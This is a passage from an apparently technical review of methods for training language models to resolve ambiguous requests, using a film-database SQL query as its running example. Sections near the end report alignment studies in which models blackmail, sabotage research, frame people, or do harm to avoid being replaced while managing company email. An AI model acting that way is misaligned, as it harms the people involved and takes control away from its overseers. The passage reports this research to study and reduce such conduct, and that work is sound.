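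Smaller models depended more on penalties. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained models on 1,800 grade-school mathematics problems and averaged their scores on five tests. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 32.8 percent to 36.0 with rejection sampling and 37.3 with GRPO. With 0.5 billion parameters, the score rose from 19.8 to 25.6 with GRPO but fell to 8.7 with rejection sampling, as the model's answers shrank to almost nothing within 20 training steps.

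Carrino and colleagues blame the lack of negative feedback, but the way they selected responses may also have contributed. They gave a small reward for the right format and kept the highest-scoring response to every problem, so when all eight answers were wrong, the model could still learn to imitate a well-formatted wrong one. A model that solves few problems would see many such examples. A developer who uses rejection sampling for misreadings could avoid this by keeping nothing when no response passes.

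### Learning from successes or failures alone

Zhu and colleagues tested the effects of reward and penalty separately. In each pass through 7,500 mathematics problems, they sampled eight responses per problem. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only by rewarding correct responses and another only by penalizing wrong ones. The table shows how often the models solved a problem in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of competition problems, and AIME's are harder.

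| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with rewards at one tenth strength | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on correct responses improved the model's first attempts but left it unable to solve some problems that the untrained model could solve with enough attempts. Rewarding one correct solution takes probability from all the others, including correct ones. Penalties keep the alternatives available, and entropy stayed close to its original level when training used penalties alone. The AIME results at 256 attempts are less certain because the test has 30 problems, and penalties alone and no training differed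 by only two.

A second experiment is more relevant to misreadings. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without a long reasoning stage, and it solves 94.5 percent of MATH problems in one attempt when it uses that stage. Zhu and colleagues trained it with the stage switched off. Penalties alone raised its score to 94.0 percent, while training on correct responses alone didn't improve it. Penalties can apparently bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't normally use. They might therefore help a model that recognizes an ambiguity when asked about it but ignores it when answering.

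Penalties work less well on other models. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models, using a harder set of mathematics problems. Rewards alone and penalties alone each helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though less than both together. Each alone damaged a Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. With Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only general training on text, rewards alone taught the model to guess answers without working them out. Penalties alone kept moving probability away from likely tokens until the model sometimes produced garbled text.

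Tang and colleagues also counted the short word sequences in each response that had not appeared earlier in training. Penalties alone produced the most new sequences and rewards alone the fewest. New sequences aren't necessarily better, since garbled text can also be new. But models trained only on penalties did better on held-out problems than models trained only on rewards, despite doing worse on the training problems. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, weighting penalties twice as heavily as rewards worked best.

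These results weaken Cheng's argument that negative feedback is enough. Cheng relied on experiments by Zhu and colleagues, who themselves found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of penalties alone, and that a small reward for correct answers prevented the decline.

Tang and colleagues had more success by strengthening the penalties on the tokens the model was surest of in wrong responses and the rewards for the least likely tokens in correct ones. This raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average on five tests from 44.1 to 48.7 percent. The method could have difficulty with the film query, because the tokens the model is surest of there are probably standard SQL keywords, which the right query also needs, and not the misplaced bracket.

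### Penalties when the check is incomplete

A check that accepts many wrong answers can still be right about those it rejects. In Xu and colleagues' measurements, every program or puzzle solution that failed a check was wrong, as were about 96 percent of the mathematics answers that the model rejected on review. Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), therefore penalizes the rejected responses and never rewards the accepted ones. The loss for each rejected response is

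L = (a / n) · (2 / β) · log( 1 + [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^β )

Here n is the number of responses sampled for the request and a is the number that the check accepted. The penalty weakens slowly as the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. At the researchers' setting of β = 0.1, the penalty on a response that has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability still has 77 percent of its initial strength.

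The factor a/n makes penalties stronger when the model has found more acceptable alternatives, and removes them when it has found none. Suppose 16 samples for the film request contain 11 both-genres queries, four questions and one right query. A check that only compares query results rejects the questions too, so it accepts one response, and each of the 15 failures gets a weight of 1/16. If eight responses had passed, each failure would get a weight of 1/2, and the total penalty would be about four times as strong. If the model writes the right query with probability 0.05, all 16 samples fail 44 percent of the time, and in those cases the request has no effect on training.

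The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with the incomplete checks and tested it with complete ones. The table's last column is the average for three other collections of programming problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. "Mostly penalties" is Zhu and colleagues' method with rewards at one tenth strength.

| Training on CodeContests | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
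| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% | 23.7% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% | 23.3% |
| Mostly penalties | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% | 27.7% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% | 29.5% |

Only the last column measures performance on new problems, because the other columns test the CodeContests problems the model trained on. The gains from penalties carried over to the other collections, unlike GRPO's. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 40 CodeContests problems that the untrained model could not, and failed to solve only two that the untrained model could.

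The first column matters more to someone who receives a single answer. NOPO raised that score by less than two points, while GRPO raised it by 12. On LiveCodeBench, 25.3 percent of NOPO's first attempts were correct, slightly below the untrained model's 26.0 percent. The penalties made a correct program more likely to appear among many attempts, but hardly more likely on the first. Training also became unstable if it continued too long, so the researchers used the last version saved before that happened.

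NOPO helped least on OlympiadBench, where the model reviewed its own math answers. With 16 attempts, NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO on Qwen3-4B and 0.5 points lower on Qwen3-8B. The reviews had caught only 9 to 13 percent of wrong answers, so there were few mistakes to penalize. A critic that shares the model's misreading of what people want would likewise catch few mistakes to train on.

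### What carries over to misreadings

Apart from the work on clarifying questions, these experiments used mathematics, logic and programming problems in which the request was clear and the difficulty was in solving it. None of the comparisons between rewards and penalties tested whether a model understood what someone meant.

Variety helps in a different way when the request is unclear. A mathematics problem can have many correct solutions, so a model that can still produce several has more ways to succeed, whereas two readings of the film request are not interchangeable. A model that writes the right query 5 percent of the time will include it in 16 attempts more than half the time, but the person still has to recognize it. Keeping both readings available helps if the model then asks a question or uses a clue from earlier in the conversation. If it picks one without doing either, the person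 may still get the wrong films.

Leaving out requests on which every sample fails is a more serious problem. It makes sense in mathematics, where the question may just be too hard. With misreadings, total failure can mean that the model strongly favors the wrong reading, even though it could easily write the right query if someone explained what they wanted. If the model had a 0.05 probability of writing the right query, four samples would all fail 81 percent of the time. The model would then learn nothing from the request under rejection sampling, GRPO or NOPO, so these methods do least to correct the misreadings it makes most consistently.

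## Does the correction carry over to new requests?

A model can learn from a request it never handles correctly if the reward gives credit for partial success. In IntentRL, the training method that Saparina and Lapata illustrate with the film request, the model lists the possible readings and writes a query for each, and an incomplete list still earns part of the reward. They also tested the trained model on a different collection of databases, which is one of the most direct tests of whether training on ambiguous requests carries over to new ones.

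### Rewarding a complete list of readings

The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous:

Ambiguous request: reward = m / |A| (recall)

Clear request: reward = m / |P| (precision)

Here A is the set of valid answers in the data, P is the set of answers the model gives, and m is the number of valid answers it finds. For database questions, the model finds an answer if one of its queries returns the same result.

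The film request has two valid answers, so the both-genres query alone gets a reward of 1/2 and the two queries together get 1. The counterpart request ("both with a 20M budget") has only one valid answer, so the both-genres query alone gets 1, and adding the thrillers-only query lowers the reward to 1/2. The reward therefore discourages the model from settling on one reading of an ambiguous request, which lowers recall, and from treating clear requests as ambiguous, which lowers precision.

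The model can still get a high reward by taking a shortcut, and which shortcut gets the highest reward depends on the training data. About 30 percent of Ambrosia's training questions are ambiguous, and Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. The table shows the average reward for three strategies, assuming two readings per ambiguous request and no mistakes in the SQL.

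| Strategy | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Always give one query | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Always give two queries | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Give two only when the request is ambiguous | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The experiments fit this arithmetic. The trained model found every valid reading for 74.1 percent of Ambrosia's ambiguous questions with rebalancing, but for only 9.2 percent without it. On Abg-CoQA, the questions about reading passages, rebalancing led the model to list too many answers. Precision on clear questions was 82.1 percent without rebalancing and 40.7 percent with it, so on average more than half of the answers that the rebalanced version listed for a clear question were unnecessary or wrong.

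Ambrosia's clear questions are a good test of how the model handles requests with only one reading. There are about 2.3 of them for every ambiguous question, which is also the average number of readings per ambiguous question, so they are probably the annotators' spelled-out versions of those readings. Training raised Qwen3-4B's recall on the clear questions from 22.0 to 88.7 percent and its precision from 18.8 to 74.7 percent, so learning to list readings did not make it worse at requests that have only one.

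### Readings that repeated sampling doesn't find

Before training, extra attempts at a question hardly ever produced a different reading. Saparina and Lapata gave the untrained model an ordinary prompt that asked for a single SQL query. One attempt per question found 21.2 percent of the valid readings of Ambrosia's ambiguous questions. Five attempts found 24.2 percent, and so did ten. Even ten attempts never found all the readings of any ambiguous question. On clear questions, ten attempts raised the success rate from 56.3 to 66.7 percent, so the extra attempts corrected some faulty SQL but didn't change the reading. The experiment used only the standard sampling settings, and more varied sampling might find more readings.

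Asking for a list of readings didn't help much either. With that prompt, the untrained model found all the readings for 3.8 percent of the ambiguous questions. GPT-5.4, a much larger model from March 2026, did so for 16.0 percent at its highest reasoning effort.

Rejection sampling and penalties would help little here, but IntentRL has an advantage because the model writes its readings one after another. The both-genres reading is already in its context when it writes the next one, whereas separate samples are generated without that context and tend to repeat the same reading.

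### From one collection of databases to another

Saparina and Lapata tested transfer on AmbiQT, a set of 1,954 ambiguous questions about real databases with more complex structures than Ambrosia's artificial ones. For example, a request for the ids of all students is ambiguous when the database has both an admission number and a roll number. The table compares IntentRL with ordinary fine-tuning on the same Ambrosia questions.

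| Qwen3-4B | All readings found, Ambrosia | All readings found, AmbiQT | Precision, AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3.8% | 9.3% | 27.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 58.8% | 9.1% | 51.4% |
| IntentRL | 74.1% | 49.1% | 58.2% |

The fine-tuned model did well on Ambrosia, but on AmbiQT it found all the readings no more often than before training. Its higher precision on AmbiQT shows that it did write more valid queries. Saparina and Lapata conclude that it had learned patterns particular to Ambrosia, such as common query templates, instead of how to recognize ambiguity.

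The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though. IntentRL's model reasoned about the request before answering, and the fine-tuned model did not, because its training data contained no reasoning to imitate. That difference may explain part of the better transfer.

AmbiQT's questions are ambiguous because a word could refer to several columns or tables, and the training data from Ambrosia also includes this kind of vagueness. The test therefore shows transfer to new databases but not to a new kind of ambiguity, and it contains no attachment ambiguity like the film request's. Saparina and Lapata also report no results for clear questions about AmbiQT's databases. Only clear questions could reveal whether a model lists extra readings for every question, because on ambiguous ones it would get credit for any extra readings that happened to be valid.

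A complete list also leaves the choice to the person, even when an earlier remark has already settled the meaning. Abg-CoQA comes closer to testing whether a model uses such remarks, since its questions depend on a passage and on earlier turns of the conversation. On Abg-CoQA, the model listed many unnecessary answers and, according to an error analysis, sometimes ignored important context from previous turns. IntentRL is good evidence that a model can learn to notice other readings, but weaker evidence that it learns to work out which one the person meant.

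### Preferences learned without looking at the picture

Preference training can also fail to carry over because nothing in the DPO loss makes the model use the request. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, found a clear case of this in models that answer questions about images. They trained one copy of Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 examples that each contained an image, a question and two responses. They trained another copy on the same examples without the images. They tested both copies on questions *with* images, using MMHalBench, which checks whether a model describes things that aren't in the image. The copy trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

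So the benefit of the training must have come mainly from the text. The model could learn, for instance, which style of answer people prefer without learning to check an answer against the picture. After ordinary DPO, Bunny often accepted false statements about the image when they appeared in the question.

The remedy adds pairs in which the response stays the same and the image changes. For an image m_w, a randomly cropped copy m_l, a question q and the preferred response y_w, the additional loss is

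L = −log σ( r(m_w, q, y_w) − r(m_l, q, y_w) )

where r is the same scaled log-ratio as in DPO. As with the swapped requests in IOPO, a score that ignores the part of the input that changes can't lower this loss. The full method, mDPO, also includes a term that keeps the preferred response from losing probability.

| Model | Training | MMHalBench score (0 to 6) | Responses with invented details | Share of objects mentioned |
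|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | None | 2.11 | 58% | 75.6% |
| Bunny 3B | DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 74.1% |
| Bunny 3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA 7B | None | 2.19 | 57% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA 7B | DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA 7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 52.4% |

The last column comes from a separate test, AMBER, and shows how many of the objects in a picture the model mentioned. Bunny mentioned fewer after mDPO, so it may have invented fewer details partly because it described less. LLaVA mentioned about as many as before training, but it also improved less on MMHalBench.

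Wang and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the input has several parts. A conversation does, so developers could run the same experiment on text. Suppose the training data include remarks like the earlier one about liking only thrillers with a decent budget. A developer could train a second copy of the model on the same pairs with those remarks deleted. If the two copies do equally well on new conversations that contain such remarks, the first copy didn't learn to use them.

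### Scoring a response without its prompt

Models that score text, which developers sometimes use to choose preferred and rejected responses, can also make little use of the request. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from the input of reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. A model that answered each problem once averaged 64.4 percent on four tests. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, the average rose to 66.5 percent with the question included and 66.1 percent without it.

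A worked solution usually reveals most of the problem it solves, so many mistakes are visible without the question. A misreading sometimes can't be seen without the question, because a correct solution to the wrong problem is internally consistent. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed the reward models' scores more than removing the questions did, and replacing the numbers in the question often changed them even more. A reward model may detect a gross mismatch, but these experiments don't show whether it would detect one as subtle as a misread budget scope.

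Ordinary preference data may also give a model little reason to learn this. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trained a model to judge how well a response fits its prompt. At best, the model distinguished preferred responses from rewritten versions 87.7 percent of the time. But it did little better than chance at distinguishing preferred from rejected responses in 300 pairs about helpfulness, mathematics and safety. The rejected responses apparently fitted their prompts about as well as the preferred ones, whereas the two film queries differ only in their fit.

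Standard tests of reward models compare only responses to the same prompt, so a model can do well on them even if its scores depend little on the prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) check this dependence more directly by scoring each response again under wrong prompts and measuring how far the score falls. They also found that accuracy on same-prompt comparisons can be misleading. Of three reward models that differed only in their training targets, the one that ranked responses to the same prompt most accurately was worse than another at picking good responses from a pool covering many prompts.

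For misreadings, the most informative wrong prompt would be the counterpart. The both-genres query should score well after "both with a 20M budget" and badly after a remark that any horror film will do. An unrelated prompt about cooking would be too easy a test, because almost any scorer would give a low score to an SQL query as an answer to it.

### Fewer calculation errors, more misunderstood problems

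Preference training can raise a model's accuracy even while the model misunderstands more problems than before. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had models insert small errors into their own correct solutions to mathematics problems, such as by changing the result of a sum or dropping a term. They then used DPO to train each model to prefer the original steps to the altered ones, and correct solutions to incorrect ones. This raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH from 52.2 to 59.9 percent.

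The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find and classify the first error in each wrong solution. Calculation errors had fallen, but errors outside the targeted types, mainly misunderstandings of the problem or of a concept, had risen. The number of these other errors rose, not just their share, even though the model got fewer problems wrong overall. They rose slightly more after ordinary DPO.

Training may have made the model worse at understanding problems, but there are less worrying explanations. GPT-4o recorded only the first error in each solution, so removing an early arithmetic error could expose a later misunderstanding. It also misclassified 4 of the 50 solutions checked, and a few calculation errors mislabeled as misunderstandings could account for part of the small increase. Even if these explanations are right, training didn't reduce misunderstandings, and a reader couldn't tell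 that from the accuracy gain of nearly eight points.

The two film queries differ by one pair of brackets, so they look much like the edited solutions. A model trained on such pairs might place its brackets more carefully but still misunderstand what the budget applies to. Counting correct queries wouldn't reveal this, so a developer should also ask the model to state its reading of the request in words and count how often that reading is wrong.

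### Comfort when the person wants practical help

The test in the mathematics study was not designed to measure misunderstandings, but the benchmark in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) measures a failure that closely resembles them. For example, a person who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first, and the model mostly offers reassurance. Raters score a response by imagining it without its supportive sentences. If what remains is noticeably thin, the response counts as displaced, meaning that comfort has replaced the help the person asked for.

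The benchmark has 230 scenarios of four kinds. Some contain a hard constraint, such as a debt at 24 percent interest that makes the person's plan to invest in cryptocurrency a bad one. Others combine a constraint with distress. A third kind contains only distress. The person wants sympathy, so the scoring is reversed and unrequested problem-solving counts as the failure. The last kind contains neither a constraint nor distress, so there is little reason for a model to fail.

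OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, is useful here because its developers released versions from before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after DPO. It came out in 2024, before the benchmark existed, so its preference data can't have been tailored to these scenarios. The table shows how often each version failed.

| Scenario | Scenarios tested | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
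|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint and distress | 65 | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Constraint only | 65 | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Distress only | 35 | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| Neither | 65 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning left the number of failures for constraint and distress unchanged, while DPO reduced it from 34 scenarios to 9. Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate fell similarly, from 46.2 percent in the original version to 12.3 percent in the version its developers trained to follow instructions. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the rejected responses from that of the preferred ones, because DPO uses both.

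The distress-only scenarios help test whether DPO simply taught OLMo-2 to give practical advice to everyone. If it had, the model should have done much worse on them. Its failure rate rose from 31.4 to 34.3 percent, a difference of one scenario, so there is no sign that this happened. But a model that had become better at judging what people want should have given less unwanted advice, and OLMo-2 didn't. With only 35 scenarios, the test could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

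Some of the improvement seems to have been more general. In the scenarios with neither trigger, the failure rate fell from 13.8 percent to zero, although nothing in those requests was likely to prompt misplaced comfort. Ariel and Laban attribute the earlier failures in these scenarios to incoherent or unconversational responses. If DPO removed a similar number of such failures from the scenarios with constraint and distress, about 25 points of the 38.5-point drop would be due to less displacement.

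Two AI judges scored the three versions, and human scores showed the same trend. The two authors rated 25 responses from each version, across all kinds of scenario. Based on their average score, 24 percent of responses were displaced before fine-tuning, 32 percent after it and 4 percent after DPO.

Results for other models confirm that the two failures can occur separately. DeepSeek-V3 never offered comfort in place of help in the scenarios with constraints, but gave unwanted advice in 22.9 percent of the distress-only ones. GPT-4o-mini offered comfort in place of help in 32.3 percent of the scenarios with constraints, but gave unwanted advice in only 5.7 percent of the distress-only ones. GPT-5.4, a newer model, did well on both, with rates of 0 and 5.7 percent.

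Displacement may not always be a misreading. A model might understand that the person wants practical help but avoid giving bad news. Ariel and Laban consider it plausible that models misjudge whether people want information or support, but their scores don't distinguish misjudgment from avoidance.

### Training on scenarios like the test

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training on scenarios similar to its test with training on quite different material. It studies misconduct, so its results apply to misreading only by analogy. The test uses fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases.

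The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios and sampled the model's responses. Another model checked the responses, and the researchers kept about 10,000 that showed good behavior, a method called rejection sampling. Fine-tuning on these lowered the misconduct rate only to 15 percent, even though every example showed the model passing up a very similar chance to misbehave.

They then generated new responses to such scenarios with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act openly, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses tended to explain why the misconduct would be wrong, rather than merely avoiding it. Training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 percent.

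Training on scenarios like the original tests nearly eliminated misconduct on those tests, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the audits of the experimental models are better evidence.

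A different dataset, made up of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the model gives a thoughtful answer, did better. The model itself faces no temptation and uses no tools. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct on the original tests about as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model showed the least overall misconduct in the audits.

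Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than demonstrations of good behavior, but the evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasons from that of the writing quality. For the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, and skipping this step raised the misconduct rate to 19 percent. The rewriting could have changed much more than the explanations.

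For the film request, the first dataset would correspond to thousands of film requests, each paired with the right query. The second step would add the reason, such as "You said any horror film is fine, so I applied the budget only to thrillers." The advice conversations suggest a more ambitious experiment, which would train the model to help someone interpret an unclear message, without writing any queries. If that training also reduced misread database requests, it would be much stronger evidence of repair than a good score on more film requests.

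### The same examples can teach different rules

A set of examples often fits several rules, and the model may learn one that the developer didn't intend. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this with preferences about cheese in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the preferences mainly in terms of affordability, and another on documents that explained the same preferences mainly in terms of American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. When asked about unrelated subjects, the first copy favored cheaper art and transport, while the second favored more pro-American political positions.

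Preference pairs that always favor the thrillers-only query have the same kind of problem, because a model could also satisfy them by attaching every phrase to the nearest noun. Documents that explain the intended rule might steer the model toward it, but the researchers tested this method only on values and misconduct.

In the tests of misconduct, a model managing a company's email discovered that it might be replaced and could do harm to prevent this. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations with a single reply. Training on explanatory documents before this fine-tuning reduced Qwen2.5-32B's misconduct rate from 68 to 5 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 54 to 7 percent. Fine-tuning without the documents, but with written reasoning in the examples, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. With much more fine-tuning data, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, so explanations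 may matter most when examples are scarce.

The researchers also compared rules without explanations to rules with them. After training on the unexplained rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a rule to justify harmful behavior in 20 percent of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12 percent, and explaining the reasons for the original rules reduced it to 2 percent.

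## What changes inside the model

Besides testing a model on new requests, researchers can examine its internal computation, mainly with probes, which read information from it, and steering, which alters it.

### Reading and changing an internal state

A language model represents each token in a request as a long list of numbers, called a state. It updates the states in a series of steps, called layers, and predicts the next token from the state that comes out of the last layer.

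A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a state as its input. To find out whether a model registers ambiguity, a researcher runs it on many requests with known labels, records the state h at one layer, and looks for weights w and a constant b that make

p = σ(w · h + b)

close to 1 for ambiguous requests and close to 0 for clear ones. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe also classifies new requests correctly, the state contains information that separates the two kinds. But the model may never use that information, and the probe may have found something that merely accompanies ambiguity, such as the length of the question. A classifier that sees only which words a request contains is a useful comparison. If it does as well as the probe, the probe reveals little about what the model has worked out.

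Activation steering changes the state while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction, often the average difference between the states for two kinds of request, and α sets the size of the push. If the push makes a model ask a question where it would have guessed, the change in its state caused the change in its behavior. This doesn't show that v is how the model itself represents ambiguity. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared steering vectors like v for 950 concepts with the features found in the model Gemma-2-2B by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking states into simpler parts. The vectors recovered the matching features at most 0.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

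For the film request, a probe could test whether the model's internal state represents one reading more strongly than the other before the model writes any SQL. Steering that state toward the thrillers-only reading could then test whether doing so removes the brackets from the query.

### Neurons that signal ambiguity

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (September 2025), Zhang, Duan and colleagues trained probes on pairs of factual questions to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. One pair matched "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" with a version that specified the NBA game. The probes classified 90.7 to 97.1 percent of new questions correctly, depending on the model and the dataset.

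The researchers call the numbers in the state neurons, and most of this signal came from very few of them. They added random noise to the neurons with the largest probe weights and measured how far accuracy fell. One neuron was enough to carry a strong signal in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and three were enough in Llama 3.1 8B. The same neurons stood out in both datasets.

The researchers then steered each model on 500 ambiguous questions that it had answered directly, and counted how often it now asked for clarification or declined to answer. They also steered in the opposite direction on 500 questions where the model had asked or declined. The table gives the results for one dataset, AmbigQA.

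| Steering | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward asking or declining, ambiguity neurons only | 18.0% | 52.0% | 13.2% |
| Toward asking or declining, all neurons | 68.8% | 62.8% | 53.6% |
| Toward answering, ambiguity neurons only | 20.2% | 56.2% | 18.4% |

Changing one to three numbers out of thousands clearly affects behavior, but it is less certain what those numbers represent. The clear questions were the ambiguous ones with details added, so a probe could do well by detecting length or the presence of a date. The paper's main comparisons don't include a classifier that sees only the words. The signal was also strong within the first five layers, which fits a simple cue at least as well as a judgment about meaning. The steering direction came from contrasting clear questions with ambiguous ones that the model had declined to answer or asked to have clarified,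 so it may encode a general tendency to hold back.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence from six newer models, though it studied missing information rather than competing readings. Two of its datasets consist of nearly identical pairs, such as a math problem with and without a necessary quantity. The probes did far better on these pairs than a classifier based on words, which did no better than chance. Probes trained on one set of math problems also worked on another, scoring 0.77 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These models seem to register that something is missing, beyond what a list of the words would reveal.

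The probes worked less well in conversations where the user revealed one requirement per message. Probes trained on single questions indicated too early that the model had enough information in 74 to 98 percent of these conversations. Probes trained on the conversations did better, but at any one turn they were about as accurate as the word-based classifier.

The same control is possible for the film request. "Show thrillers with a 20M budget and horror films" uses the same words but applies the budget only to thrillers. If a probe can tell many such pairs apart, including pairs with new sentence patterns, the model must encode something about their structure.

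### Two different faults

A model that detects an ambiguity but guesses anyway has a different fault from one that never detects it. *Knowing but Not Showing* found the first pattern in models' behavior. They often called a question ambiguous when asked, but almost never mentioned the ambiguity when answering the question.

In the first case the model already has the information, and training has to connect it to a different action. Preference pairs that favor a question over a guess could do this, and penalties alone might be enough. In the second case the model lacks the information, so penalizing guesses could only teach it to rely on a surface cue, such as asking whenever a list ends in a condition. It would first need training in which the distinction matters, for example on requests that use the same words in a different order and have different correct queries, or on complete lists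 of readings, as in IntentRL. A failed probe is only weak evidence for the second case, because the model may hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Acting on the signal may not be enough either. Kamiński and colleagues had models ask a clarifying question whenever a probe indicated that information was missing, and a simulated user answered. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

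| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Asks when the probe signals missing information | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Asks whenever information really is missing | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Restates all the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

Even perfect detection would have added less than eight points to the probe's results, and Qwen did worse with it than with no intervention. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is mostly in how models use the reply. This supports training on whole exchanges, as ACT does, over training only the decision to ask.

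### How DPO makes toxic text rarer

The most detailed studies of preference training from the inside concern toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. Many of the computing units in such a model work like switches. Unit i compares the state x with a stored key vector k_i, and adds its own value vector v_i to the state in proportion to the match:

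change to the state = Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

The function f leaves strong matches almost unchanged and reduces mismatches to nearly zero. The researchers used a probe for toxicity to find units whose value vectors make swear words and insults more likely.

They then used DPO to train the model to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. Its average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Small changes throughout the earlier layers had moved the states away from the keys, so the toxic units activated less. When the researchers multiplied the keys of just seven of these units by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458. Training had clearly suppressed the toxic units rather than removed them.

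Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later revised this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They used activation patching, which copies selected activity from one version of a model into another to measure its effect. In four models that had not yet gone through DPO, they set the 256 units most closely aligned with toxicity to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect, with the highest figure in GPT-2.

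The rest came from small shifts across almost all the units. After DPO, slightly more than half contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, and the net effect was less toxicity. Yang and colleagues imitated this without training by changing the activity of 55 percent of units by 1 percent each, in a direction that depended on whether the unit pointed toward or away from toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models but made the text slightly worse. They infer that DPO only thinly masks what the model learned before, so a disruption almost anywhere in the model might bring it back.

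If small pushes along one direction can replace DPO, perhaps DPO is itself a form of steering. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that it is, and that it changes a model's behavior without rewriting its beliefs. The argument starts from the final state h(x) and the stored vectors e₊ and e₋ for a preferred and a rejected token:

log π(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x) = h(x) · (e₊ − e₋)

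The quickest way to widen this gap is to push the state along e₊ − e₋, whatever the request. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the equation covers only one pair of tokens. When the tokens vary between examples, using a single shared direction requires a further approximation. They add that a fixed direction can't represent arbitrary behavior that depends on context.

A misreading is that sort of behavior. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), steering shifts the log-odds of a concept by a constant amount for every input. If training on film requests lowered the log-odds of the both-genres reading in this way, the shift would act like the habit of avoiding brackets and make that reading less likely on the counterpart request too.

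Some training data can make a fixed shift less useful. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works more reliably when the differences between training examples point in a similar direction. In swapped pairs, where each film query is the preferred one in turn, the differences point in roughly opposite directions and largely cancel out.

### Erasing the difference with REPO

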